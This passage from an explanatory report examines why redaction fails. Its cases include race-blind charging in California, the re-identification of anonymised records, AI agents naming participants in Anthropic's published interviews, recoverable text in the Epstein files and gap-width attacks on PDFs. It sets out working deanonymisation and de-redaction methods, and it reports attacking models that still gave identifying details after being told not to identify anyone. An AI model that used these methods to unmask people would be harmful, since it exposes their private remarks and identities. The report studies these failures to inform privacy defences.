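California does something similar on a much larger scale. Since January 2025, state law has required prosecutors to first decide whether to charge a suspect after reading a version of the police report with direct references to race removed. They then read the full file, decide again, and explain any change. The law is meant to keep unconscious bias out of the first decision.

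The California Department of Justice's *Race-Blind Charging Guidelines* (2024) require prosecutors' offices to remove all names, any stated race or ethnicity, and descriptions of skin colour or complexion for suspects, victims and witnesses. Removing indirect clues to race is optional. The guidelines' example of a properly redacted report still describes the suspect as having "long black hair".

The idea had already been tried in one large American county. In *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021) built a program that removed everything California now requires, plus hair and eye colour, street and neighbourhood names, and the names of police officers, because a prosecutor may remember where an officer works. On 30 reports that a person had also redacted by hand, the program had 97% recall and 93% precision.

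To test whether race could still be inferred, a member of the research team read redacted reports from about 400 cases and estimated how likely each was to involve a Black suspect. The reader's AUC was 65, or 70 when comparing reports in pairs. A statistical model given only the alleged crime scored 63. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues treated 63 as roughly the lowest score that redaction could achieve, because a prosecutor has to know the alleged crime. The reader's scores did not differ from 63 by a statistically significant amount, so the Harvard Computational Policy Lab's *Mitigating bias in charging decisions with automated race redaction* describes the redaction as "close to the theoretical limit".

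However, a machine-learning model scored 75 on the same redacted cases. It was also given the suspect's age and sex and labels such as "gang-related", which prosecutors also saw, so the wording of the reports may explain only part of its advantage. Even so, the redaction was close to the limit only for one human reader, who had seen the answers to just 15 redacted reports beforehand, and a prosecutor with years of experience in the county might notice more.

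Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested the program's successor, bc2, which they developed themselves. It uses the language model GPT-4.1. Prosecutors in half of California's 58 counties have adopted bc2 and used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

The researchers first checked for missed items in 1,067 police reports from across the United States. At least one detail that California requires offices to remove appeared in 98.2% of the reports before redaction and 3.3% afterward. The second figure rose to 6.7% when the researchers also counted locations, which bc2 removes although the law doesn't require it. An earlier version of bc2 had failed on 30% of reports by that broader measure, partly because it overlooked police abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man. The researchers fixed these mistakes but retested on the same reports,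 and they acknowledge that the true failure rate may be somewhat higher as a result. Prosecutors' offices reported incomplete redaction in 0.7% of cases, which suggests users don't notice or don't report most of the misses.

Walia and colleagues then asked how well someone could predict race if the redaction missed nothing. They had the AI model Grok 4.3 score 1,445 reports for clues that the arrested person was not white, with separate scores for categories such as clothing, vehicles, housing and manner of speaking. They fitted a statistical model to all the scores, then refitted it without the clues that each kind of redaction would remove. The table compares their results with those of the earlier trial.

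| What the model could use | Chohlas-Wood and colleagues: was a suspect Black? (AUC) | Walia and colleagues: was the arrested person non-white? (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| The full report | 92 | 82.1 |
| What is left after removing only what California requires | not tested | 70.2 |
| What is left after the program's broader redaction | 75 | 62.7 |
| The alleged crime and little else | 63 | 52.9 |

The two columns aren't directly comparable because the studies covered different questions and places. Walia and colleagues also compared reports only with others from the same county, since a prosecutor already knows the county's population.

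In the audit, perfect compliance with the law would remove about 41% of the predictive signal that the full report adds to the bottom row. The broader redaction would remove about 66%, mostly because it also takes out addresses, neighbourhoods and businesses. These shares are approximate, because the two redactions' margins of error overlap slightly. Grok also seems to have scored the full reports, so a stated race could have influenced its judgement of the clothing or the car. That would make the redacted versions seem to reveal more than they do.

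Still, a law that requires removing every mention of race but not the street address has an obvious gap, because the address helps to predict a person's race. Jiang and colleagues worked in the other direction, using medical and personal details to predict where people lived. Walia and colleagues recommend that California add locations to the list of details to be redacted.

### The content that has to stay

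Readers need to know the alleged crime in a police report and the diagnosis in a clinical note, so a redactor can't remove them, and whatever can be inferred from them is the minimum that leaks. In these studies that minimum was fairly low, since the alleged crime only weakly predicted race and the diagnosis only weakly predicted the patient's borough.

Most of the remaining leakage came from content that is useful but not strictly necessary. A redactor could remove it, but the text would then be less useful. Walia and colleagues would keep a victim's exact words even if the dialect hints at race, because a prosecutor may need them to judge the case. A patient's job or housing may help explain an illness. Each clue reveals little alone, but a model can combine the many clues in a long note.

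Jiang and colleagues call perfect de-identification of clinical text "technically impossible". Their diagram supports that claim if "perfect" means no leakage. Whether a particular redaction is good enough depends on how strongly the remaining text correlates with the missing fact. The same model that did poorly at inferring a borough from a diagnosis identified the patient's sex from scrubbed notes more than 99.7% of the time. Pronouns no doubt helped, but even without them, a mention of a pregnancy or a prostate operation would still reveal the patient's sex.

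A hazardous detail in an AI's technical answer is probably more like the patient's sex than the borough, because it has to fit the steps around it. Weakening the clues without removing them all is also less useful here than in police reports. A prosecutor who is less sure of a suspect's race has less opportunity to act on a prejudice, but somebody trying to complete a dangerous procedure may need to guess the missing detail correctly only once.

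Before relying on redaction, an AI company could measure the leakage by asking a capable model to guess the missing detail, first from the user's question alone and then with the redacted answer as well. Morris and colleagues suggest something similar for hospitals, which could keep masking text until an attack succeeds on fewer than, say, 1% of notes. A good score would be evidence only that the redaction works against readers no more capable than the test model. In the California research, redaction looked nearly perfect when tested with a human reader, but less effective when a machine read the same reports.

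## Interviews and online posts: naming people from redacted text

Hospitals and prosecutors' offices mostly choose who reads their redacted text, but anyone can read a published interview or forum post and compare it with everything else on the web. Researchers have known since the 1990s that such comparisons can identify people in records that have had their names removed, but until recently each attempt took skill and time.

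### How ordinary details add up to a name

In the best-known early case, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the insurance records of the governor of Massachusetts. A state agency had released the records of 135,000 patients without their names or addresses, but with each patient's sex, date of birth and five-digit ZIP code. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) recounts that she found the governor's records by matching the released data to the voter list for the city of Cambridge, which cost $20 and gave the same three details next to each voter's name.

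*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) explains why the match worked. Cambridge had five ZIP codes, and its voters' birth dates spanned about 100 years. With two sexes, there were 2 × 5 × 365 × 100 = 365,000 possible combinations of sex, ZIP code and birth date for only 54,805 voters. That is nearly seven combinations per voter, so most voters probably had a unique one.

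Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project* estimates that 87% of people in the United States are probably unique by ZIP code, gender and date of birth. The figure falls to 53% with town in place of ZIP code and 18% with county, which is why privacy rules often require vaguer locations. Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* repeated the calculation with the 2000 census and got 63% instead of 87%.

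In August 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, replacing each user's name with a number. User 4417749 had searched for homes in a particular subdivision, several people with the surname Arnold, and landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia. *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (Schneier, 2006) quotes the *New York Times* report that traced these searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn. Her surname was a missed item because AOL had not redacted the searches themselves. The town and subdivision were indirect identifiers.

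The Netflix ratings contained no surnames or towns. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, found that two to eight ratings could be enough to pick out a subscriber's record, even if the ratings were approximate and the dates were wrong by up to two weeks. Suppose one in 100 of 500,000 subscribers has rated a film. Knowing that someone rated it leaves 5,000 candidates. If people choose their films independently, a second film of the same popularity leaves 50, and a third leaves fewer than one on average.

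No single film identifies anyone, so Netflix could not have solved the problem by deleting a list of revealing films. Narayanan and Shmatikov argue that a publisher can't know in advance which details an attacker will have, because they differ from one target to the next. One subscriber may have talked to a colleague about a thriller, and another about a documentary.

### Anthropic's published interviews

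In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI at work. Anthropic had redacted some identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 of which seemed to discuss published research. An AI agent (a model that can run web searches and act on the results) looked for the publication discussed in each of the 24.

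The agent found the right publication for six of the scientists, or about 5% of the total. Some of these publications were theses, which identified the interviewee outright because they have a single author, while papers with several authors only narrowed the choice. The agent also gave its highest confidence rating to a seventh match, but Li checked it by hand and rejected it because the project was probably still under review.

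The matches relied on details about methods, results, timelines and the make-up of research teams. The AI interviewer had asked each scientist to describe a recent project, and its follow-up questions drew out more detail. Redacting all these details would have removed much of the interview. Being identified could hurt the participants, some of whom had criticised colleagues or expressed doubts about their own technical skills.

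Li told Anthropic about the problem the day after the release. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to publication of the raw transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying information. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the consent terms on the dataset's page but had taken no further action by January 8, 2026. However, the script for the general workforce interviews included the assurance that people's answers "won't be personally attributed to you".

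Two later studies found more matches. Lermen and colleagues ran an agent on 33 of the scientists and judged that it had named nine correctly and two wrongly. It refused or gave no name for the other 22. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tried all 1,250 interviews. Their first run gave a confident answer for 124, but in 60 of those cases the agent had only found Anthropic's dataset online. After repeated runs, they kept 43 matches (3.4% of the interviews). In nearly all of these, the same person came up in at least three of four runs.

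None of these studies had a list of the participants' real names to check against. Repetition rules out some lucky guesses, but an agent can make the same mistake three times.

### Tests with known answers

To get more reliable numbers, Lermen and colleagues tested the agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, personal links and account names from a summary of each user's posts, but left in employers, cities and interests. The agent named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest.

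These users are probably easier to find than most, since people who advertise their identity have little reason to be careful. How often the agent succeeds also depends on what people write about. In a smaller test on Reddit, it correctly named 13 of 25 people who posted in academic forums but only 9 of 36 who had asked for career advice, perhaps because the career posts were less specific.

Wen and Li found a similar pattern in 822 interviews that an AI model had written from public facts about real people. The five best of their 15 test set-ups each named about 48% of the subjects. On average, the set-ups confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. A professor's field, employer and publications are easy to look up and together identify one person, whereas actors share their film credits with large casts.

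Wrong matches matter too, because they attribute someone's private remarks to a stranger. The share of matches that are wrong depends on how many people in the collection can be found at all. Suppose an agent correctly names half of the people who can be found and wrongly names 1% of those who can't. If 20 people in a collection of 1,000 can be found, the agent will produce ten correct names and about ten wrong ones.

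Lermen and colleagues are more optimistic about accuracy. In a test that matched earlier and later comments by the same Reddit users, they estimated that a cautious attack could link 9% of matchable users with 90% of its matches correct, even if only one user in 10,000 had a match. That estimate is shaky because it requires a false-match rate of about one in a million, and they tested only 5,000 users who had no match. If the true rate were one in 2,000, which a test of that size can't rule out, nearly all the matches would be wrong.

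### Cheap searches and old releases

Li's searches cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes per interview, so trying all 1,250 would cost at most $625. Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 per profile. They point out that the agents rely on the same clues a skilled investigator would notice. Most people used to be protected because nobody would pay an investigator to read their old forum posts.

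Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, reused the Netflix and AOL releases to test AI agents. In the Netflix test, an agent had to find one subscriber among 1,000 from a few inexact ratings. With only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for Narayanan and Shmatikov's method and 53% for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, all three succeeded at least 97% of the time. The agents' accuracy advantage was therefore modest. The larger change is that an attacker can now describe the task in plain English instead of designing a matching program.

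Ko and colleagues excluded AOL users who had searched for their own names or otherwise identified themselves. From the remaining search histories, they picked 40 that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web access made ten identifications that the researchers could corroborate from public evidence. The 40 were chosen because they looked promising, so the result is weak evidence about the average user. AOL took the file down within days in 2006, but copies are still online, so it can't protect those ten people now.

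People can become easier to identify from a redacted text after its release, because readers' outside knowledge grows. The scientist in Li's seventh case, for example, may become identifiable once the paper comes out. Models also learn more of the web in training. Three models that anyone can download named between 15% and 28% of Wen and Li's artificial subjects without searching the web. Newer and older models were also compared on 143 of the interviews, chosen because at least one set-up had succeeded on them. GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, named 42% of the subjects, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, named up to 95%. Part of that gap is because the older model is small.

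An AI company has the same problem with hazardous detail. It can tighten its filter when better models appear, but it can't take back redacted answers that users have already saved.

### Data redacted to a recognised standard

The strongest defence of redaction is that most famous attacks were on badly redacted data. El Emam and colleagues reviewed the 14 successful attacks they could find up to 2010, six of them on health data. The average success rate was 26% overall and 34% for health data, but many of the studies were small, and the plausible range for health data was 0% to 74%.

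Only two of the 14 attacks were on data redacted to a recognised standard. The governor's insurance record, for example, didn't meet the Safe Harbor standard because it included a full date of birth and ZIP code. Only one attack was on health data that met a standard (Safe Harbor), and it identified two of 15,000 people, or 0.013%. El Emam and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too limited to show whether proper de-identification works. All four do consulting work on de-identification, and *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) added to their declared interests that El Emam founded the company Privacy Analytics.

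Later work mostly limits their conclusion rather than overturning it. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* notes that none of the six health attacks involved clinical text, so the review could not show that redacted prose is safe. In the hospital experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the success rate on redacted notes was about 26 times 0.013%, although that attacker had unusually good access. The review's main objection also applies to Anthropic's interviews, because Anthropic said its redaction wasn't meant to protect anyone's privacy.

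A fairer test would use text redacted under official rules. Such a test became possible in July 2026, when the European Commission set out how Alphabet must redact Google searches before sharing them with rival search engines. Alphabet must remove user identifiers and exact times. It must also check each name or word in a search against a list of those that at least 50 signed-in users have searched for.

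Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Anonymous in Name Only*, examined about 39 million redacted search records from Ireland and Spain and report that they could identify people with little effort. A rule that checks words one at a time can miss a revealing combination of common words, much as each film in the Netflix data was harmless alone. The paper's examples show that the rules can fail, but not how often. Alphabet supplied the data and has an interest in the result, because the Commission had rejected Alphabet's own proposals. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026), a separate study of the scheme, says there is still little evidence on how much risk remains in redacted search logs.

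### Rewriting the text

Language models can also help defend against these attacks. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, took 53 of Anthropic's interviews that an agent had already matched to a person or a small group. They redacted the interviews in different ways and had three AI models attack each version. They measured each version's usefulness by how many links a reader could still recover between a participant's background and their views or habits.

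| Method | Interviews still identified, out of 53 | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and similar items with Microsoft's tool | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a model with detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite by a model with brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| An earlier method of repeated rewriting | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, the researchers' new method | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |
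| Differential privacy, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

AURA first has a model with web access work out which details could identify the particular person. It then masks the risky passages, writes several vaguer replacements, and keeps the version that reveals least. The first step seems to matter most. When AURA instead worked from a fixed list of eight traits, such as age, occupation and location, the attackers still identified 3 to 14 people.

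Some of the apparent protection is probably luck, because agents don't find the same person on every run and the researchers chose interviews where an attack had already succeeded. They also say that AURA offers no formal guarantee and that stronger models may uncover what these three missed. Still, the drop from at least 26 people identified to at most seven is a large improvement. AURA also removed about a quarter of the useful information. That loss may be acceptable in an interview about working habits, but technical instructions depend much more on exact details.

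Wen and Li tested other defences on the same 143 artificial interviews. Microsoft's masking tool lowered the attackers' average success rate from 75% to 62%, and at least one attacker still identified 85% of the subjects. Swapping true details for plausible false ones lowered the average to 34%. This resembles hospitals' use of fake names, but the editing model worked from a list of true facts about each subject. Even so, several attacking models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and named the right person.

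Wen and Li also told the attacking models not to identify anyone. Average success fell to 22%, the lowest of all, but a real attacker would leave that instruction out. Of the answers that withheld a name, 58% still described the person in detail. One mentioned the subject's research fellowship in biochemical engineering and named two institutions, which would be enough for someone to find the name with a web search.

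## Court and government files: blacked-out text that was recovered

Readers of court and government files have often recovered redacted text without having to infer anything, because the words were still in the file.

### The Epstein files

The Epstein Files Transparency Act gave the US Department of Justice until December 19, 2025 to publish its records on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender. Within days, people on social media were posting text from under the black boxes in some of the documents.

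The Washington Examiner's *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files* confirmed the problem in one document, an exhibit from the US Virgin Islands' lawsuit against two executors of Epstein's estate. The newspaper could not say how many other documents were affected. One recovered line, quoted by The Washington Times (2025), alleged that the defendants had tried to conceal sex trafficking by paying large sums to witnesses who had taken part.

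Many of the other claims online were wrong. Wyatt (2025) examined the release in *A case study in PDF forensics*, written for the PDF Association, the industry body for the file format. He found faulty redactions in two older court exhibits. One was apparently the exhibit the Examiner had tested, and the other came from a lawsuit against JPMorgan Chase. The Justice Department had already published both, and neither was among the 4,085 PDFs it released on December 19 to comply with the Act.

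Wyatt checked a small random sample of those 4,085 files and found that the department had redacted them properly. It had turned each page into an image and blacked out part of the image itself, leaving no text underneath. The *Guardian* illustrated its story about recoverable text with a picture from one of these properly redacted files. Wyatt says flatly that the new files contain no recoverable text. His sample was too small to prove that, and he accepts that there may be exceptions, but the few reports of recovered text that he traced all involved documents outside this batch.

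It is not clear who drew the faulty boxes. The Examiner and many social media users blamed the Justice Department, and Wyatt also blames its past procedures. But both exhibits came from lawsuits brought by the Virgin Islands, so the territory's lawyers may have redacted them before the department obtained copies. If so, the department's mistake was publishing them without checking the redactions.

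Kaur (2025), in *‘Redact’ resurfaces with the Epstein files*, reported that the department also published the names of some survivors who had wanted to remain anonymous. The department missed these names, much as software misses some identifiers in medical notes. Elsewhere, it blacked out entire pages, and lawmakers from both parties complained that it had redacted both too much and too little.

Victims complained again after a further release in early 2026. The Daily Beast's *Trump’s DOJ Scrambles to Take Back Epstein Files* quotes a letter in which the department told a court that it had "further expedited its processes" for answering victims' concerns and taking documents down for further redaction. The German broadcaster DW later found that the department's online library still contained survivors' identifying details and that audio files were redacted inconsistently. The department did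 not respond to those findings.

Raw Story's *FBI security scare as it reveals own staff 'inadvertently' named* (2026) reports that the FBI acknowledged, in a document made public that November, that the files had named some of its own staff by mistake. The same month, the House Oversight Committee, led by the president's own party, criticised the administration for botching the release, according to Scripps News' *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026).

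### Why a black box can leave the text behind

Painting over part of a photograph of a page destroys whatever was there, because the photograph stores only a colour for each point. A PDF made with a word processor instead stores a list of drawing instructions, such as "print this sentence here". Drawing a black box over the sentence adds an instruction but leaves the original one in the file. The page looks redacted on screen and in print, but any program that reads the file can still access the words.

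Lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, made this mistake in a federal court filing in January 2019. The passages they tried to hide showed that prosecutors had accused Manafort of lying about sharing campaign polling data with a business associate. The lawyers had a strong reason to be careful, because the error exposed their own client. Free Law Project, a nonprofit that maintains a public archive of court records, uses the filing as an example in a presentation on bad redactions.

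Timothy B. Lee, then a researcher at Princeton University, made the first systematic count of such failures. The security writer Bruce Schneier introduced Lee's work in *Analysis of Redaction Failures* (2011), where he wrote that the failures were so common he had stopped blogging about them years earlier.

Lee counted failed redactions in documents from PACER, the online system for US federal court records (*Studying the Frequency of Redaction Failures in PACER*, Freedom to Tinker, 2011). Lee's software searched 1.8 million documents and found about 2,000 with redaction boxes. It flagged a few hundred that seemed to have text under the boxes, and Lee checked those by hand. The redaction had failed in 194 of them, or about one in ten of the documents with boxes.

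About 130 of the 194 documents appeared to come from commercial lawsuits, in which companies had tried to hide sales figures and other trade secrets. Others exposed medical information, addresses, dates of birth, or the names of witnesses and jurors, and one named a child. Lee's documents were not a random sample, but he estimated that thousands, and probably tens of thousands, of the documents in PACER had the same fault. PACER reportedly held about 500 million documents at the time.

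For *Story Beyond the Eye* (2023), Bland, Iyer and Levchenko later searched a public archive of more than 10 million court documents. They found 6,541 names that had been blacked out but not deleted, in 710 documents, and about 140,000 such words in all. Lee may have already found some of these documents, so the figures don't show whether lawyers have become more careful.

Sometimes the software is at fault. Bland and colleagues tested 11 redaction tools that an ordinary user would find with a web search. Two, PDFescape Online and PDFzorro, left the text in the file even when the redaction feature was used as intended. PDFzorro did remove the text if the user also chose a "lock" option. Both companies have since fixed the problem.

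Good practice can prevent almost all failures of this kind. The US National Security Agency advises redactors to replace the sensitive words with filler in the original word-processing document before creating the PDF. Lee calls this the safest approach and recommends checking the finished file as well. He also urged the federal courts to scan every new filing automatically to catch failures before publication.

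Bland and colleagues' results support this optimism. They found no text left under the redactions in three collections of government documents, including records released under freedom-of-information law and reports by inspectors general, who investigate misconduct in federal agencies. Officials told them that these agencies had much more robust redaction procedures.

Even a careful redactor can overlook some of a file's contents. In the properly redacted Epstein files, Wyatt found a hidden record of which software the department had used and when it had processed each file. That record was harmless, but the same process could have left something more sensitive. Redacting an ordinary chat answer is easier, because an AI company can delete the hazardous detail from plain text before sending anything to the user.

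### What the size of the gap gives away

Bland and colleagues also studied redactions in which the words had actually been removed. In most typefaces a "w" is wider than an "i", so a gap that fits "Lily" is too narrow for "Matthew". Many words have the same width, such as "martian", "templar" and "mineral" in Times New Roman, but the width alone can still rule out most names on a list of possibilities.

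Microsoft Word adds a second clue when it saves a document as a PDF. It shifts the letters by amounts far too small to see, and the shifts depend partly on the letters earlier in the line. If somebody later deletes a name from the PDF, the letters after the gap may stay in positions that depended partly on that name.

The researchers measured this leakage in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. A typical PDF made with Word leaked about 13 bits of information about a deleted surname, enough to pick out one person from about 8,000 (2¹³ = 8,192).

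To see how often this would reveal the missing words, they simulated redactions in *New York Times* articles. For each gap, they guessed the most common word or name that fitted, without considering the article's subject. The table shows how often these guesses were right with 10-point type.

| What was deleted | Gap width only, Times New Roman | With Word's adjustments, Times New Roman | With Word's adjustments, Calibri |
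|---|---|---|---|
| A nationality | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| A first name | 45% | 79% | 93% |
| A surname | 28% | 59% | 81% |
| A first name and surname | 4% | 20% | 38% |

The table shows the adjustments made by Word 2007 to 2016, and newer versions leaked only slightly less. Nationalities were easy to recover partly because newspapers mention a few of them very often. But even when the researchers treated all 509 nationalities on their list as equally likely, they guessed correctly 90% of the time with Times New Roman and Word's adjustments.

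Results on real documents were much weaker. The researchers could test only redactions that matched Word's spacing, clearly hid a name or something similar, and were the first on their line. They found 778 of these: 711 in records released under freedom-of-information law, 58 in inspectors general's reports and nine in a national security archive.

For 422 of the 778 redactions, nothing on the researchers' lists fitted the gap, often because the documents wrote names in a form that the lists didn't include. The paper's claim to have "deredacted" hundreds of real redactions is based on the other 356, but that usually meant narrowing the possibilities. Among the freedom-of-information records, the median was 494 possible names. The researchers narrowed only eight of the 778 redactions to a single possibility, and five of those were in the national security archive, where all nine redactions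 hid nationalities. They estimate that in about 17% of cases the software suggested names but not the right one. They describe the method as a way to rule names out.

A reader with a short list of candidates can sometimes identify a redacted name by ruling out the others. In the freedom-of-information records, the spacing cut the number of possible names about 3,000-fold on average. Suppose a report hides the name of someone in an office of 100 people. If each of the other 99 names has a 1 in 3,000 chance of fitting the gap, there is about a 97% chance that none of them fits. A colleague with a staff directory could then identify the person, although a stranger might still have hundreds of candidates.

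Most of the tools that Bland and colleagues tested did nothing to prevent this. The nine that always deleted the text still preserved the width of the gap, at least approximately. Four of them (PDFelement, Qoppa PDF Studio, Foxit and Nitro) also preserved Word's adjustments, as did Adobe's tool in one of its modes. Microsoft and Adobe acknowledged that the attacks were possible, but as of 2023 the researchers knew of no change by either company that would do much to prevent them.

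Turning the page into an image reduces the leakage but doesn't eliminate it. In a small test with ten deleted names, leakage fell from about 11 bits to about 8, so roughly eight times as many names would fit each gap. Typewriter-style fonts such as Courier, in which every letter has the same width, reveal only the number of letters. Wyatt points out that readers can therefore count the deleted letters in some of the Epstein files. The count reveals only about 3 bits about a surname, but it would be enough to distinguish two suspects whose names have different lengths.

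Digits are nearly always the same width, so a gap reveals how many were removed but not which ones. This protects a large share of court redactions. In CITP Blog's *What Gets Redacted in Pacer?* (2011), a follow-up to his survey, Lee reported that Social Security numbers accounted for 4,315 of 6,208 redacted documents. The oven temperature in the cake recipe would also be protected, since the gap would show only that it has three digits, which a baker already expects. The name of a chemical or a microbe would be easier to work out from the gap.

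The National Security Agency's method also prevents this leak, because the PDF never contains the real word or its spacing. Bland and colleagues say it is probably the only perfectly secure option. But a court or agency may not be allowed to change a document's layout, since readers need to trust that the rest of it is authentic. In that case, the researchers suggest deleting the whole line around a name, which removes more of the text. An AI company has no original layout to preserve, so it can replace every deletion with a marker of the same fixed length.

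No redaction marker helps if the rest of the sentence allows only a few answers. In a sample of 100 real redactions, three hid a pronoun, and a reader guessing between "he" and "she" will be right half the time without looking at the gap. The same would be true of an AI answer that hid which of two common solvents to use, so the company would also have to cut some of the surrounding text.

### The second copy

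Even a complete deletion fails to hide a passage if another copy of the document still shows it. Kaur notes that the Justice Department redacted the president's name in one version of a document in the Epstein files and left it visible in another. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, has documented similar inconsistency across the US government, with officials blacking out different parts of a file at different times or hiding information that was already public.

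Such mistakes are hard to avoid in a large release, just as few long clinical notes are redacted without a miss. If a name appears in 50 documents, a team that removes it correctly 98% of the time has about a 64% chance of missing it at least once, assuming independent mistakes. A missed copy can also be elsewhere in the same file, so Free Law Project advises checking the index, the table of contents and the file's hidden data.

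Correcting a redaction mistake after publication can draw attention to it. According to beSpacific's *The Epstein Files Trump’s DOJ Didn’t Mean to Show You*, the Justice Department removed or further redacted at least 16 documents it had already released. Anyone who saved the first version can compare the two and see exactly which words the department decided to hide.

Sometimes a court deliberately creates a second copy with fewer redactions. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Uncensored Documents Offer a Lesson in Redaction* (2006) describes a request by *Wired News* for records about a computer virus that had crippled border-screening systems. The US customs agency released three heavily redacted documents. *Wired* went to court, and a judge uncovered some of the text. *Wired* then published both versions, so readers could judge what the agency had considered too sensitive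 to release.

Charpentier and Lison's experiment with European court judgments showed that an original document helps a reader recover blacked-out text far more than any clue in the redacted version. An agency can reduce the risk that a reader finds an original by searching its own files for duplicates and redacting them together, but it has no control over copies held by a court, a newspaper or a member of the public.

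For an AI company, the second copy may be another answer from its own chatbot. A filter that removes a hazardous detail from 98% of answers will still let it through to someone if enough people ask, and that person can post it online. The same detail may also be available from textbooks, research papers or a competitor's chatbot, none of which the company controls.

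## Weapons and virus research: publishing with the method left out

Governments and scientific journals have tried several times to announce a discovery while withholding the method. Anyone with the right training can still try to work out the method, whereas nobody can work out a redacted witness's name from first principles. Knowing that somebody else has already succeeded also helps them.

### The hydrogen bomb article

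In 1978 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing American magazine, commissioned the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland had an economics degree and no access to classified documents. He read what was publicly available, interviewed people in the industry, and had a member of Congress send the Department of Energy questions about plutonium, which the department then classified.

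After seeing the finished article, officials offered to rewrite it without the parts they considered secret. The magazine refused, and in March 1979 the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a journalist worked it out alone.

Morland and his editors argued that everything in the article was already public and that any diligent person could find it. The government accepted that some of it was public, but said the article also contained core information that nobody had published, and that public facts can become dangerous when someone combines them. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had helped develop the weapons, swore that the article's design ideas were not in the public literature.

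In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren sided with the government. He worried that the article could save a medium-sized country time by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who left a basic idea out of their equation for a nuclear chain reaction, a mistake no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He didn't think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb also requires a large industry and many skilled people.

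Knowing that a problem has been solved can help a reader even without any details of the solution. Suppose a laboratory can think of ten approaches to a problem, each of which takes a year to test, and its scientists see only a one in five chance that any of them works. They may well decide not to start. If they then hear that a rival has succeeded with one of the ten, they know their search will succeed too, after five and a half years on average. The announcement alone makes the search worth starting. An AI answer about biology that leaves out one step can have a similar effect, if the user trusts the rest of it.

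Warren also described how the physicist G. I. Taylor had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. The number was an inferred item, which Taylor could work out because he knew the physics. Warren thought that Morland had shown a similar skill in recognising which facts mattered. This skill was central to the case, and it supported both sides. If a journalist could work out the design, a foreign government's physicists presumably could too, so censorship would achieve little. But the article would save its readers the skilled work that Morland had done.

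The ruling covered only the technical passages the government objected to, so *The Progressive* could have published a redacted version. According to *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, a newspaper report from the time, Warren made a last-minute plea for voluntary cuts but failed to get them. He saw no reason the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. The editors considered the details essential because they believed the details showed that the government's secrecy didn't work.

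The editors' case soon grew stronger. In May 1979, a researcher working for the defence found reports on hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, the government's weapons laboratory. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer from California, then wrote a long letter explaining how he thought the bomb worked, and a Wisconsin newspaper printed it on September 16. The government moved to drop the case the next day because it could no longer keep the information from the public, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November.

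The government suspected that weapons scientists had leaked information. *H-BOMB SCIENTISTS SUSPECTED OF LEAKS*, a press cutting in the CIA's archive, gives another explanation, that any mistakes Hansen and Morland had in common could have come from the same public sources. It also reports that government lawyers asked the court to keep protecting the secret filings in the case because some were more sensitive than the article. The government had therefore produced documents that revealed more than the article while arguing over what to cut from it. It had also confirmed that Morland was at least partly right, which readers of a small magazine could not otherwise have known.

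### Designing a bomb from open literature

The US government already had evidence of how much trained people could work out for themselves. From 1964 to 1967, the weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, ran the Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown next country to get the bomb. The laboratory hired a few physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, and asked them to design a working atomic bomb using only unclassified sources.

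The physicists couldn't run experiments, so they described them in writing, and the laboratory's specialists told them what the results would have been. They chose to design the harder of the two basic types of bomb. After about three person-years of work over two and a half years, they had a design that the laboratory judged credible.

The experiment is good evidence that secrecy about the basic design would not hold back a competent team for long. It is weaker evidence about untrained people, since all the participants had doctorates in physics. They were also given reliable test results, whereas a real weapons programme would need equipment and time to produce its own. They did not have to obtain the nuclear material, which is usually the harder problem. The bomb they designed was an atomic bomb, which is simpler than the hydrogen bomb in Morland's article.

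The government later released the experiment's summary report with large parts blacked out. Readers can still learn that a handful of new graduates succeeded and roughly how long they took.

### The bird flu papers

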